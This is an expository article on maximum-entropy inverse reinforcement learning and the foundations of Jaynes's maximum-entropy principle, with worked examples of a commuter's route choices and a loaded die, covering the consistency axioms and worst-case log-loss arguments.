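# Maximum entropy, inverse reinforcement learning and the rational demonstrator

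## Entropy, constraints and learning goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. A researcher records the behaviour of a demonstrator, which can be a person, an animal or a machine, and looks for a reward function that would account for it. A reward function gives numerical scores to states and actions. Route planning is a typical use. Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a model that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery.

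Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so every method needs a further rule for choosing among them. Many methods use the maximum-entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, a reasoner adopts the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the known facts. Supporters have defended it as logic, as protection against the worst case and as a fair description of how people choose. Critics reply that people make systematic mistakes, and that treating those mistakes as random will lead to wrong conclusions about what people want.

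### Entropy and constraints

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p, which is zero for a certainty and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With base-2 logarithms, surprise and entropy are measured in bits. Each side of a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, so the coin's entropy is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprise of 0.152 bits and tails has a surprise of 3.322 bits, so the coin's entropy is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

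Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution p departs from a reference distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The relative entropy of the 90/10 coin from the fair coin is 0.531 bits, which is the fair coin's entropy of 1 bit minus the biased coin's entropy of 0.469 bits. The same subtraction works for any number of outcomes as long as the reference is uniform, so raising a distribution's entropy is the same as moving it closer to the uniform distribution. Relative entropy is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the two coins changes it to 0.737 bits.

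The maximum-entropy principle is to adopt the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that satisfy the known constraints. A constraint is usually a stated average. Suppose a driver has three routes to work, with 0, 5 and 10 miles of motorway, and an observer knows only that she averages 5 motorway miles a trip. She may always take the 5-mile route (entropy zero), toss a coin between the other two (1 bit), or use each route a third of the time (1.585 bits). All three distributions fit the average, but the principle favours the last because it has the highest entropy. If the average were 8 miles, the maximum-entropy distribution would be roughly 8% for the route with no motorway, 24% for the 5-mile route and 68% for the 10-mile route. Each extra 5 miles then multiplies the probability by about 2.9, an exponential pattern typical of maximum-entropy solutions when the constraint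 is an average.

### Decisions over time

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions.

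The driver's commute is a much smaller one. At home she has three actions. The town road takes 30 minutes and the mixed route takes 28. The motorway takes 20 minutes if it is clear, which has probability 0.8, and 50 minutes if it is jammed, which has probability 0.2. Let the reward be minus the number of minutes, received one step after the choice, and let γ be 0.9.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected total discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ)]. Always taking the motorway is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × −20 + 0.2 × −50) = −23.4. The mixed route is worth −25.2 and the town road −27, so the motorway is optimal. Tossing a coin between the town road and the motorway is worth −25.2, the average of the two. Randomising never beats the best single action here. More generally, Rawat and Rust point out that, except in exact ties, the optimal policy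 of an ordinary Markov decision process picks one action in each state with certainty. Real drivers vary their routes, and a model of their behaviour has to explain why.

### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. In the inverse problem, an observer might know the roads, the odds of a jam and what a driver does, and try to infer the driver's reward function. If the driver takes the motorway every morning, she might dislike long journeys or like motorways. A reward of zero everywhere would also explain her choice, because every policy would then have a value of zero and none would be better than hers.

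Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, the computer scientists who introduced the problem to machine learning, treated this as the central difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and called its size a problem of degeneracy. To choose from that set, they used a heuristic that picks the reward separating the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives, which linear programming can compute efficiently. This rules out the zero reward, but nothing in the driver's behaviour shows that her preferences are as sharp as possible.

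Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that the reward stays undetermined even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more observations of the same kind do not help. In their analysis, it does help to see a demonstrator with the same reward act under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. An observer who watches the commuter on a day when the motorway is closed learns how she ranks the other two routes, which the observer could not learn from any number of ordinary mornings.

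### Matching feature averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to put the ambiguity aside when the aim is only to perform as well as the demonstrator. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as the lane a car is in or whether it has just hit something. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature averages, the discounted totals of each feature that the policy produces on average:

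value of π = w · μ(π)

Here w is the list of unknown weights and μ(π) is the list of feature averages. If a learner's feature averages lie within ε of the demonstrator's, and the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the learner's value differs from the demonstrator's by at most ε. The bound holds for any such weights, so the learner doesn't have to find the true ones.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. Once the margin falls to ε, choosing one of the listed policies at random at the start of each run, with suitable probabilities, gives feature averages within ε of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng say that the procedure may not recover the true reward.

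Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a driving simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. After 30 iterations for each style, they picked a policy by inspection, and each one qualitatively reproduced the demonstrated style. When the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstration scored 0.117 on the collision feature and the learned policy scored 0.133, and the learned weight on collisions was positive. Lane use matched less closely, as the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%. Abbeel and Ng could not score the results against a true reward because nobody had specified one for any of the styles.

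Ziebart and colleagues objected that feature matching is also ambiguous. Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing among them. The commuter, for example, averages 5 motorway miles a trip whether she always takes the mixed route, tosses a coin between the other two or uses all three equally. If she cares only about motorway miles, the choice makes no difference to her. But perhaps she alternates between town road and motorway because the mixed route crosses a railway line where she once had an accident. A learner that counts only motorway miles could match her average and send her over the crossing every day. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens gradually when the features miss part of the reward, with a loss proportional to the largest part missed, but for this driver that part may be large. Ziebart and colleagues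 resolved the ambiguity by choosing the maximum-entropy distribution over paths.

### The softmax rule

Their solution belongs to a family of models in which better options are more likely without being certain. For a single choice, the softmax rule (or Boltzmann rationality) says:

P(a) = exp(β v(a)) / Σ exp(β v(b))

where v(a) is the value of option a and the sum runs over all the options b. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly better options are favoured. Take two routes whose values differ by 1, with β = 1. The better route has probability e / (e + 1) = 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%, and the worse one 27%. At β = 0 the split is 50 to 50, and at β = 5 it is better than 99 to 1.

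Only the product of β and the value gap enters the formula. A gap of 2 at β = 0.5 gives the same 73 to 27 split, so choices cannot show whether a person cares a lot and chooses sloppily or cares a little and chooses carefully. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of fixing the temperature at 1 and measuring all rewards in those units.

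Fixing β still leaves a family of rewards when decisions follow one another. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the whole family for a demonstrator whose policy π is of the softmax type and whose task ends at a fixed time T:

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

The function ν can take any values, except that it must be zero at the end. It adds a bonus for being in a state and subtracts the expected bonus in the next state, so the total along any path shifts only by an amount fixed at the start. If ν is zero everywhere, the reward equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's own choice probabilities. Any policy that gives every action some chance therefore fits some reward. Unless a researcher restricts the reward function, for instance to a few features, behaviour in one environment can never be evidence against the softmax model.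 The ambiguity also arises outside softmax models. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that a whole set of rewards fits the behaviour whether one assumes the demonstrator is optimal or follows either of two common softmax-type models.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses the same mathematics for a different task, despite the confusingly similar name. It takes the reward as given, and the designer adds a bonus for the entropy of the policy. The agent then maximises reward plus σ times entropy, and the best policy is a softmax with β = 1/σ. With a value gap of 1 and σ = 1, always taking the better option scores 1, a coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193 (with entropy in natural logarithms), and the 73 to 27 split scores 1.313, the maximum. Rawat and Rust explain that this appeals to engineers because an agent that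 keeps trying every action goes on learning about all of them. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward. In the formulation of *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), the researcher assumes that the demonstrations came from an agent that maximises reward plus entropy, and looks for the reward that brings the model's distribution over behaviour closest, in relative entropy, to the demonstrator's.

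### Whose uncertainty?

That assumption is about the demonstrator. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that nobody can infer a reward from a policy without assuming something about how the two are related. Under the softmax formula, a split of 73 to 27 can describe either an observer's ignorance or noise in the demonstrator's choices, and much of the dispute over maximum-entropy methods is about which is meant.

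On the ignorance reading, the probabilities describe the observer's uncertainty about what the driver will do. The driver may have good reasons for every trip, but the observer knows only some averages and assumes nothing more. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the person always takes the best option, but the observer can't see part of the reward, such as the value of dropping off a parcel in town. Under a particular assumption about how this hidden part varies, the observer's probabilities take exactly the softmax form.

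On the noise reading, the driver herself chooses randomly, taking the worse route 27 times in 100 through inattention or because she likes variety. Rawat and Rust find that some of the inverse reinforcement learning literature assumes a direct preference for randomising, but they doubt this assumption because it is not clear to them why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. Ziebart and colleagues use both readings. They justify their distribution as favouring no path more than the data require, and they also recommend it because demonstrated behaviour is noisy and imperfect.

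The same evidence affects the two readings differently. If the driver actually takes the worse route 10 times in 100, the noise model with β = 1 is wrong about her, whereas the ignorant observer has only learned a new constraint. The readings also lead to different actions. A self-driving car that takes over her commute and treats the 27 trips as errors will use the motorway every day. If she had a parcel on each of those days, the car will overrule her 27 times when she was right.

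## Maximum entropy as a rule of rational inference

Jaynes held the ignorance reading in its purest form. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes came across Claude Shannon's work on communication as a graduate student and later showed that Shannon's entropy and the entropy of thermodynamics follow from the same logic. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, argued that the maximum-entropy distribution is the least biased estimate the given information allows. A reasoner who adopts any other distribution is more certain than the known facts warrant and must have assumed something beyond them. For example, an observer who knows only that the commuter averages 5 motorway miles a trip has no grounds for ruling out the mixed route. Jaynes added that the estimate is the best available on that information whether or not experiments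 later agree with it.

*Honesty in Inference* (2004), American Scientist's review of Jaynes's posthumous book, explains that in his view, someone who gives heads a probability of one half is reporting that they have no reason to expect heads rather than tails. They are not making a claim about the coin, which might be bent. Jaynes still wanted the probabilities to be objective, and his basic demand was that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) contrasts this with the "personalistic" school of the statistician Leonard Savage, who allowed two people with the same evidence to hold different opinions. Jaynes limited his demand to testable information, meaning statements that any proposed distribution clearly either satisfies or violates. For example, an average of 8 motorway miles is testable, but a report that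 Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a number might exceed 100 is not.

The argument takes for granted that low entropy and unwarranted assumption are the same thing. Hunter (2013), in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, defends this step against the information theorist Richard Hamming, who pointed out that by the mathematical definition the most informative book is one with its letters chosen at random. Hunter replies that such a book gives the most information about its own letters and none about the world, so the example only changes what the information is about. He then argues that the everyday notion of information leads to the mathematical definition. Learning that two independent events both happened should give the sum of the information each would give alone. Their joint probability is a product, and the logarithm is the only well-behaved function that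 turns products into sums, so the information in an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is also the measure of its surprise.

### The exponential form

Let the possible outcomes be x₁ to xₙ, let f(x) be a measured quantity such as motorway miles, and let F be its known average. The task is to maximise −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ while keeping Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) = F. The method of Lagrange multipliers deals with the two conditions by adding each to the objective with an unknown weight:

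L = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) − F)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 + α + λ f(xᵢ) = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives exp(α − 1) × exp(λ f(xᵢ)). The first factor is the same for every outcome, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so

pᵢ = exp(λ f(xᵢ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λ f(xⱼ))

The remaining unknown, λ, is the number that makes the average equal F. If the uniform distribution already has that average, λ is zero. With several known averages, the exponent is a sum of such terms, each with its own multiplier.

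A short check confirms that this is the maximum. Let q be any other distribution with the same average. Since log pᵢ = λ f(xᵢ) − log Z, the average of −log pᵢ is log Z − λF under both p and q, and therefore

H(p) − H(q) = D(q‖p)

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Every other distribution that fits the average therefore has lower entropy than p, and the difference is its relative entropy from p.

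The result has the form of the softmax rule, with f in place of the value and λ in place of β. The derivation has no premise about what produces the outcomes, so it would also hold for a driver who never makes a mistake and for things that make no choices.

### A loaded die

Jaynes's best-known example is of that kind. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* presents it as he did in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. Someone has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, whereas a fair die would give about 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss.

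The measured quantity is the number of spots, so face k has a probability proportional to exp(λk). The average is 4.5 when λ is about 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot. The table compares this distribution with two others that have the same average. Entropies are calculated with natural logarithms and given in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

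| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.0544 | 0.0788 | 0.1142 | 0.1654 | 0.2398 | 0.3475 | 1.614 |
| Only 4s and 5s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Only 1s and 6s | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.611 |

A fair die has an entropy of 1.792 nats, so learning the average removes about 0.18 nats of uncertainty. Adopting the second distribution means claiming to know that the die never lands on 6, and adopting the third means claiming the same about 4.

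Maximum entropy does not guarantee a good forecast of the next throw. The most probable face is 6, and a bet on it would lose about two times in three. Jaynes warned that predictions are reliable only for quantities on which the maximum-entropy distribution is sharply peaked. In an example about an impurity atom in a crystal, he knew only that the average of the cosine of its position was 0.3. His estimate of the squared sine, which must lie between 0 and 1, was 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so it was almost uninformative. With an average cosine of 0.95, the estimate became 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12.

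### Counting sequences

Another of Jaynes's arguments applies when an experiment can be repeated. Suppose that ten throws of the die total 45 spots. Five 4s and five 5s give that total and can occur in 252 orders. One 1, one 3, two 4s, three 5s and three 6s also give it and can occur in 50,400 orders, 200 times as many. With a hundred throws in the same proportions, the more varied mixture can occur in more than 10³² times as many orders.

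In general, N throws in which face i comes up mᵢ times can occur in

W = N! / (m₁! m₂! … m₆!)

orders. Write fᵢ for the frequency mᵢ/N. By Stirling's approximation for the factorials of large numbers, (1/N) log W approaches −Σ fᵢ log fᵢ, the entropy of the frequencies. Finding the frequencies that can occur in the most ways is therefore the same problem as finding the maximum-entropy distribution. For two sets of frequencies with entropies H and H′, the ratio of their counts grows roughly as exp(N(H − H′)), which soon becomes enormous.

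The concentration theorem describes the amount, ΔH, by which the entropy of a sequence's frequencies falls short of the maximum. If every sequence of N throws with the stated average is counted equally and N is large, 2NΔH approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of squares, called the degrees of freedom, is the number of outcomes minus the number of known averages minus 1.

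The identity from the previous derivation shows why. Since each sequence has the right average, its shortfall ΔH equals D(f‖p), and for frequencies close to p this is about ½ Σ (fᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. Multiplying by 2N gives

2NΔH ≈ Σ (Nfᵢ − Npᵢ)² / (Npᵢ)

The right-hand side is the usual chi-squared statistic for comparing observed counts with expected ones. Jaynes (1989) says in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, written in 1979, that he noticed the connection by accident. While rechecking calculations on Rudolph Wolf's dice data, he saw that NΔH was half of chi-squared in every case.

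The die has six outcomes and one known average, which leaves 4 degrees of freedom. A chi-squared variable with 4 degrees of freedom has a 95% chance of being below 9.49. For N = 1000, about 95% of the sequences therefore fall short of the maximum entropy by less than 9.49/2000, or 0.0047 nats, so their entropy is above 1.609. About 99.99% have an entropy above 1.602. Sequences made up only of 4s and 5s, whose entropy is at most 0.693, are a vanishingly small fraction.

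This argument assumes that all sequences should have equal weight before the average is known, which is the same as assuming that the throws are independent and the six faces equally probable. It also treats the constraint as the exact average of the throws in question, whereas an observer often has the average of a past sample and wants to predict future throws.

### When the forecast fails

Jaynes did not claim that the counting argument proves what will happen. He imagined two observers of the same experiment, Mr A and Mr B, where Mr B knows one more average than Mr A. In the commuter's case, both know that she averages 8 motorway miles, and Mr B also knows that she takes the mixed route on 10% of her trips. Mr A assigns probabilities of about 8% to the town road, 24% to the mixed route and 68% to the motorway. Mr B assigns 15%, 10% and 75%, the only figures that fit both facts. The extra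 fact reduces the entropy from 1.16 to 1.05 bits. Over a few hundred trips, Mr A will see that she takes the mixed route far less often than he expected.

Neither man has reasoned badly. Jaynes claims that if the analysis includes every constraint that operates in the experiment, the maximum-entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely ones. When the forecast keeps failing, Mr A learns that he has left out a constraint. The gap between the forecast and the observed frequencies suggests that it involves the mixed route and perhaps the railway crossing.

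Jaynes thought the principle most useful in just these cases, and he gave a historical example. By 1900, physicists knew that the methods of Josiah Willard Gibbs gave wrong heat capacities. Gibbs's procedure amounted to maximising entropy for a given average energy, and real systems always had less entropy than it predicted. Physicists concluded that there must be a further constraint. They eventually found that energy comes in discrete levels, which was the beginning of quantum theory. The example supports using the principle to find gaps in one's knowledge. But someone who must act on the first forecast, before the gap shows up, has no assurance that it is right.

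### Four requirements of consistency

The counting argument relies on repeated trials, so it does little to justify maximum entropy for a question that arises only once. In *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1980), Shore and Johnson justified the principle without repeated trials and without first assuming that entropy measures information. They considered any rule that takes a starting distribution q and a set of constraints and returns a new distribution p. They then looked for the rules that are consistent, meaning that different ways of working the same problem give the same answer, and set four requirements for consistency.

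Uniqueness means that each problem has a single answer. It excludes, for instance, the rule of making the largest probability as small as possible. If an observer knows only that the commuter takes the motorway half the time, the largest probability is at least one half, and any split of the other half between the two remaining routes satisfies the rule.

The answer must also be the same in any system of coordinates. Suppose one observer describes a trip by its average speed and another by its duration, and each knows only the range of possible values. If both maximise ordinary entropy, they get different distributions, because the first spreads probability evenly over speeds and the second evenly over durations. Relative entropy avoids this disagreement if both start from the same distribution, each expressed in their own coordinates, because it depends only on the ratio of new to old probabilities.

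Under subset independence, information about one group of outcomes should not change the relative probabilities within another. Suppose the observer starts with 20% for the town road, 30% for the mixed route and 50% for the motorway, then learns that roadworks have reduced the motorway's share to 25%. This news is irrelevant to the choice between the other two, so their odds should stay at 2 to 3. Minimising relative entropy preserves these odds, giving 30% and 45%. Minimising the sum of squared changes adds 12.5 points to each, giving 32.5% and 42.5%, which changes the odds without justification.

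System independence concerns separate systems, such as two commuters in different cities. Suppose the observer knows only that each takes the motorway on 70% of days. The starting distribution gives equal probability to the four combinations of motorway or not for each driver. Minimising relative entropy multiplies the separate probabilities, giving 49% for both on the motorway, 21% for each case in which only one of them is, and 9% for neither. Another rule minimises the sum of the squared changes in probability, each divided by the starting probability. It passes the roadworks test, but here it gives 45%, 25%, 25% and 5%. These figures make the drivers' choices dependent, although the observer has no information connecting them. The second driver is on the motorway 64% of the time when the first is, and 83% of the time when the first is not.

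Several works trace how these requirements lead to a single formula. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) begins with subset independence, which reduces the quantity to be optimised to a sum with one term per outcome. Invariance under a change of coordinates then restricts each term to the form pᵢ h(pᵢ/qᵢ), where h is a function still to be found.

System independence fixes h. Write r for the ratio p/q. Setting the derivatives to zero, as in the derivation above, makes some function g(r) equal to a sum of multiplier terms. For two separate systems, the ratio for the pair is r₁r₂, while the multiplier terms are those of one system plus those of the other. So g(r₁r₂) must equal a function of r₁ plus a function of r₂. Only the logarithm, up to constants, behaves in this way, and working back from g to h gives a logarithm again. The reasoner must therefore minimise

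Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

which is relative entropy. When q is uniform, this is the same as maximising entropy.

Shore and Johnson's proof assumes that a reasoner should choose by optimising some function, and it depends on a strong reading of system independence. On a weaker reading, analysing two systems together or separately must give the same result only when the observer knows that they are independent. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) points out that the proof requires a stronger assumption, that the reasoner may treat any two disjoint systems as independent. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) calls this a hidden assumption that Shore and Johnson made inadvertently, and the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink showed that without it a family of other entropies also meets the requirements.

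Defenders openly accept the strong reading. Jaynes held that someone with no information about correlations should not assume any, because a correlation lowers the entropy and so adds something the data do not contain. He showed that, given only the expected number of successes in n trials, the maximum-entropy distribution over sequences of results is the familiar one from ordinary probability theory, for independent trials with a constant chance of success. According to *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), Steve Pressé and collaborators similarly argued that the rival entropies introduce biases the data do not warrant.

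Subset independence also assumes that someone who learns a new probability for an event learns only how likely the event is. Hunter illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. If someone learns that a coin has a physical chance of 2/3 of landing heads, she has reason to doubt that it came from the US mint, and she still has reason to doubt it if she supposes that the next toss lands heads. Seeing a single toss land heads would not have raised that doubt. Hunter thinks that a defender of maximum entropy can answer the example, but he concludes that the axioms are persuasive only to the extent that each is persuasive by itself. He considers the argument from least information the better justification for maximum entropy.

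*Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (Toda, 2011) starts with a measure of the information gained when the probability of a proposition moves from p to q. Toda requires that the gain be the same whichever intermediate steps the reasoner takes, that it not depend on the scale used for probabilities, and that it be zero when nothing changes. Together with smoothness and a preference for a positive sign when the probability rises, these requirements yield log(q/p). Toda then assumes that a reasoner should be as conservative as possible, keeping the average gain, which is relative entropy, to the minimum that the new information requires. This procedure gives Bayes's rule when the new information is that some proposition is true, but whether the two agree for other kinds of information is disputed. To reach maximum entropy, Toda also has to assume that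 a reasoner with no information gives every outcome the same probability, which makes the result depend on how the outcomes are listed.

### Maximum entropy in logic

Logicians arrived at a parallel result about inference processes, which are rules that take a set of statements about probabilities and select one distribution that satisfies them. Paris and Vencovská (1990), in *A note on the inevitability of maximum entropy*, showed that maximum entropy is the only inference process that obeys certain principles of common sense. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, later argued that a single such principle is enough to characterise it.

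Paris describes the context of his result as rather narrow. An inference process uses only the statements it receives, so the result applies only to a reasoner who has written down everything relevant that she knows. It does not yet apply to an observer who has recorded the commuter's average motorway mileage but also vaguely remembers her saying something about a railway crossing.

The philosopher Jon Williamson continues to develop this line of thought as objective Bayesianism. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2024), he presents an inductive logic based on Jaynes's principle and argues that it overcomes problems in both the subjective Bayesian approach and Rudolf Carnap's earlier inductive logic. His version extends to first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" or "some" members of a domain. When the domain is infinite, the original principle can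 fail to pick out an answer. In an endless series of tosses, for example, a fair coin adds 1 bit of entropy per toss and a 90/10 coin adds 0.469 bits, so both totals are infinite and cannot be compared. Williamson therefore replaces maximum entropy with maximal entropy, which requires only that no other distribution do better and allows more than one answer. He keeps the motivation Jaynes gave in 1957, that a reasoner should not commit herself on matters the evidence leaves open. Subjective Bayesians allow her to commit herself on such matters as long as her opinions are consistent.

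## Maximum entropy as protection against the worst case

A second defence of maximum entropy treats forecasting as a game, and it doesn't rely on any claim about what anyone ought to believe. The forecaster announces a probability for each outcome, and an imaginary opponent, nature, chooses the distribution that produces the outcomes. Nature can choose any distribution that satisfies the known constraints. The forecaster's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. When a die lands on 6, her loss is 0.693 nats if she gave 6 a probability of one half, and 4.605 nats if she gave it 1%. The maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast that minimises her expected loss in the worst case the constraints allow.

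Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, proved the result for a game about codes. An observer wants to transmit the results of an experiment and chooses the length of the codeword for each outcome. Nature chooses a distribution consistent with the way the experiment was set up, and the observer's loss is the average length of the message. Shorter codewords for some outcomes require longer ones for others, and an efficient code uses −log₂ q(x) bits for an outcome of probability q(x), ignoring rounding to whole bits. Choosing a code therefore amounts to choosing a forecast, and the average length is the expected log loss in bits. Topsøe showed that if the permitted distributions form a convex set (any mixture of two of them is also permitted), the lowest average length the observer can guarantee equals the maximum entropy, and only one code achieves it.

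Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) present the equilibrium of this game as a more basic principle than maximum entropy, because the game includes an observer who must use the distribution. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) developed the general theory in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, extending the analysis from log loss to other penalties. They remark that Topsøe's result had attracted little attention in the 25 years since he published it.

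### The same loss whichever distribution is true

The proof is short when the constraint is a known average. Let F be the average of f(x). As the previous section derived, the maximum-entropy distribution is then p\*(x) = exp(λ f(x)) / Z. A forecaster who announces it and sees outcome x pays

−log p\*(x) = log Z − λ f(x)

Her loss is a constant plus a multiple of the quantity whose average she knows, so her expected loss is log Z − λF under every permitted distribution. One of these is p\*, which is also her forecast, so this expected loss equals the entropy H(p\*). Grünwald and Dawid call a forecast with the same expected loss under every permitted distribution an equaliser rule.

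For the die that averages 4.5, log Z is 3.283 and λ is 0.371. The forecaster's loss is 2.912 nats if the die lands on 1, and it falls by 0.371 with each extra spot, to 1.057 if the die lands on 6. If the die lands only on 4 and 5, half the time each, her expected loss is (1.799 + 1.428)/2 = 1.614. If it lands on 1 30% of the time and on 6 70% of the time, her expected loss is 0.3 × 2.912 + 0.7 × 1.057, which is also 1.614. The table compares her expected loss with that of two other forecasters. One gives every face the same probability. The other suspects that the die lands only on 4 and 5, and gives those faces 45% each and the rest 2.5% each.

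| True die | Maximum-entropy forecast | Uniform forecast | 45% each on 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy die | 1.614 | 1.792 | 2.518 |
| Only 4s and 5s | 1.614 | 1.792 | 0.799 |
| Only 1s and 6s | 1.614 | 1.792 | 3.689 |

The uniform forecast is an equaliser too, so equal losses are not enough to make a forecast the best. The rest of the proof shows that no other forecast has a worst case as low as 1.614. Suppose the forecaster announces q and nature chooses p\*. Her expected loss is then

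E_p\*[−log q(X)] = H(p\*) + D(p\*‖q)

Any forecast other than p\* therefore has an expected loss greater than H(p\*) under at least one permitted distribution. The uniform forecast's expected loss exceeds H(p\*) by 0.178 nats. The third forecaster's exceeds it by 0.904 nats when the die follows p\*, and by even more when the die lands only on 1 and 6.

The proof doesn't require repeated throws or the assumption that unrelated systems are independent. The forecaster could have announced any distribution, including one with the wrong average, but her best choice still satisfies the constraint. Grünwald (2013) points out in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* that a forecaster who believes p\* is the true distribution will incur exactly the average loss she expects, even if p\* is wrong.

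The same holds for an observer who only wants to predict the commuter's route and knows that she averages 8 motorway miles a trip. His forecast of about 8%, 24% and 68% for the three routes has an expected log loss of 1.16 bits whether she divides her trips 40 to 60 between the mixed route and the motorway or 20 to 80 between the town road and the motorway.

### Who pays log loss?

For a sender who wants short messages, log loss directly measures message length. Grünwald also gives the example of a gambler. A ticket for any face of the die costs 1 unit and pays 6 if that face comes up. If she bets only once, she maximises her expected winnings by putting everything on the most likely face. If she reinvests all her money after every throw, she loses everything with this strategy the first time another face comes up. Over many independent throws, her capital grows fastest if she divides it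 to maximise the expected logarithm of the share on the winning face, which is the same as minimising expected log loss. Grünwald calls this strategy Kelly gambling.

A gambler who divides her money according to the maximum-entropy distribution multiplies it by exp(1.792 − 1.614), or about 1.2, per throw in the long run with any die that averages 4.5. A gambler who splits her money between 4 and 5 triples it on every throw if the die shows only those numbers, but loses everything on the first 6. When the tickets have unequal odds, the same argument leads to minimising relative entropy from a starting distribution that reflects the odds.

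Many people who need a forecast are neither compressing data nor reinvesting their winnings. Grünwald concludes that it may be better to think of the maximum-entropy distribution as "wrong yet useful". Whether it is a reasonable stand-in for the truth depends on the consequences of the forecaster's mistakes in a given prediction task.

### A different entropy for each loss function

Grünwald and Dawid's answer is to let the loss function determine the entropy. Let L(x, a) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome is x. The generalised entropy of a distribution P is the lowest expected loss available to someone who knows P:

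H_L(P) = min over a of E_P[L(X, a)]

If the action is to announce a forecast and the penalty is log loss, the best action is to announce P, and H_L is ordinary entropy. If the action is to guess a number and the penalty is squared error, the best guess is the average, and H_L is the variance. If the action is to name the outcome and the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, H_L is 1 minus the largest probability.

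The worst-case theorem still holds under certain conditions, including that the set of permitted distributions is convex. The protective action is then one of the best actions against the distribution that maximises H_L. Machine-learning researchers still use this framework. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) applies it to an entropy defined for matrices and also links each entropy to a choice of loss.

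The Brier score shows how much the answer can change. For each possible outcome, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others), squares it and adds up the results. A forecast q therefore scores

1 − 2q(x) + Σ q(y)²

when outcome x occurs, and its generalised entropy is 1 − Σ p(x)². For the expected score to depend only on the average number of spots, the score must change by a fixed amount with each extra spot, so q must do so too. The protective forecast now rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. For the die that averages 4.5, it gives the six faces 2.4%, 8.1%, 13.8%, 19.5%, 25.2% and 31.0%, and its expected score is 0.776 whichever permitted die is true. The exponential forecast scores 0.709 against a die of 1s and 6s but 0.823 against a die of 4s and 5s, so its worst case is higher.

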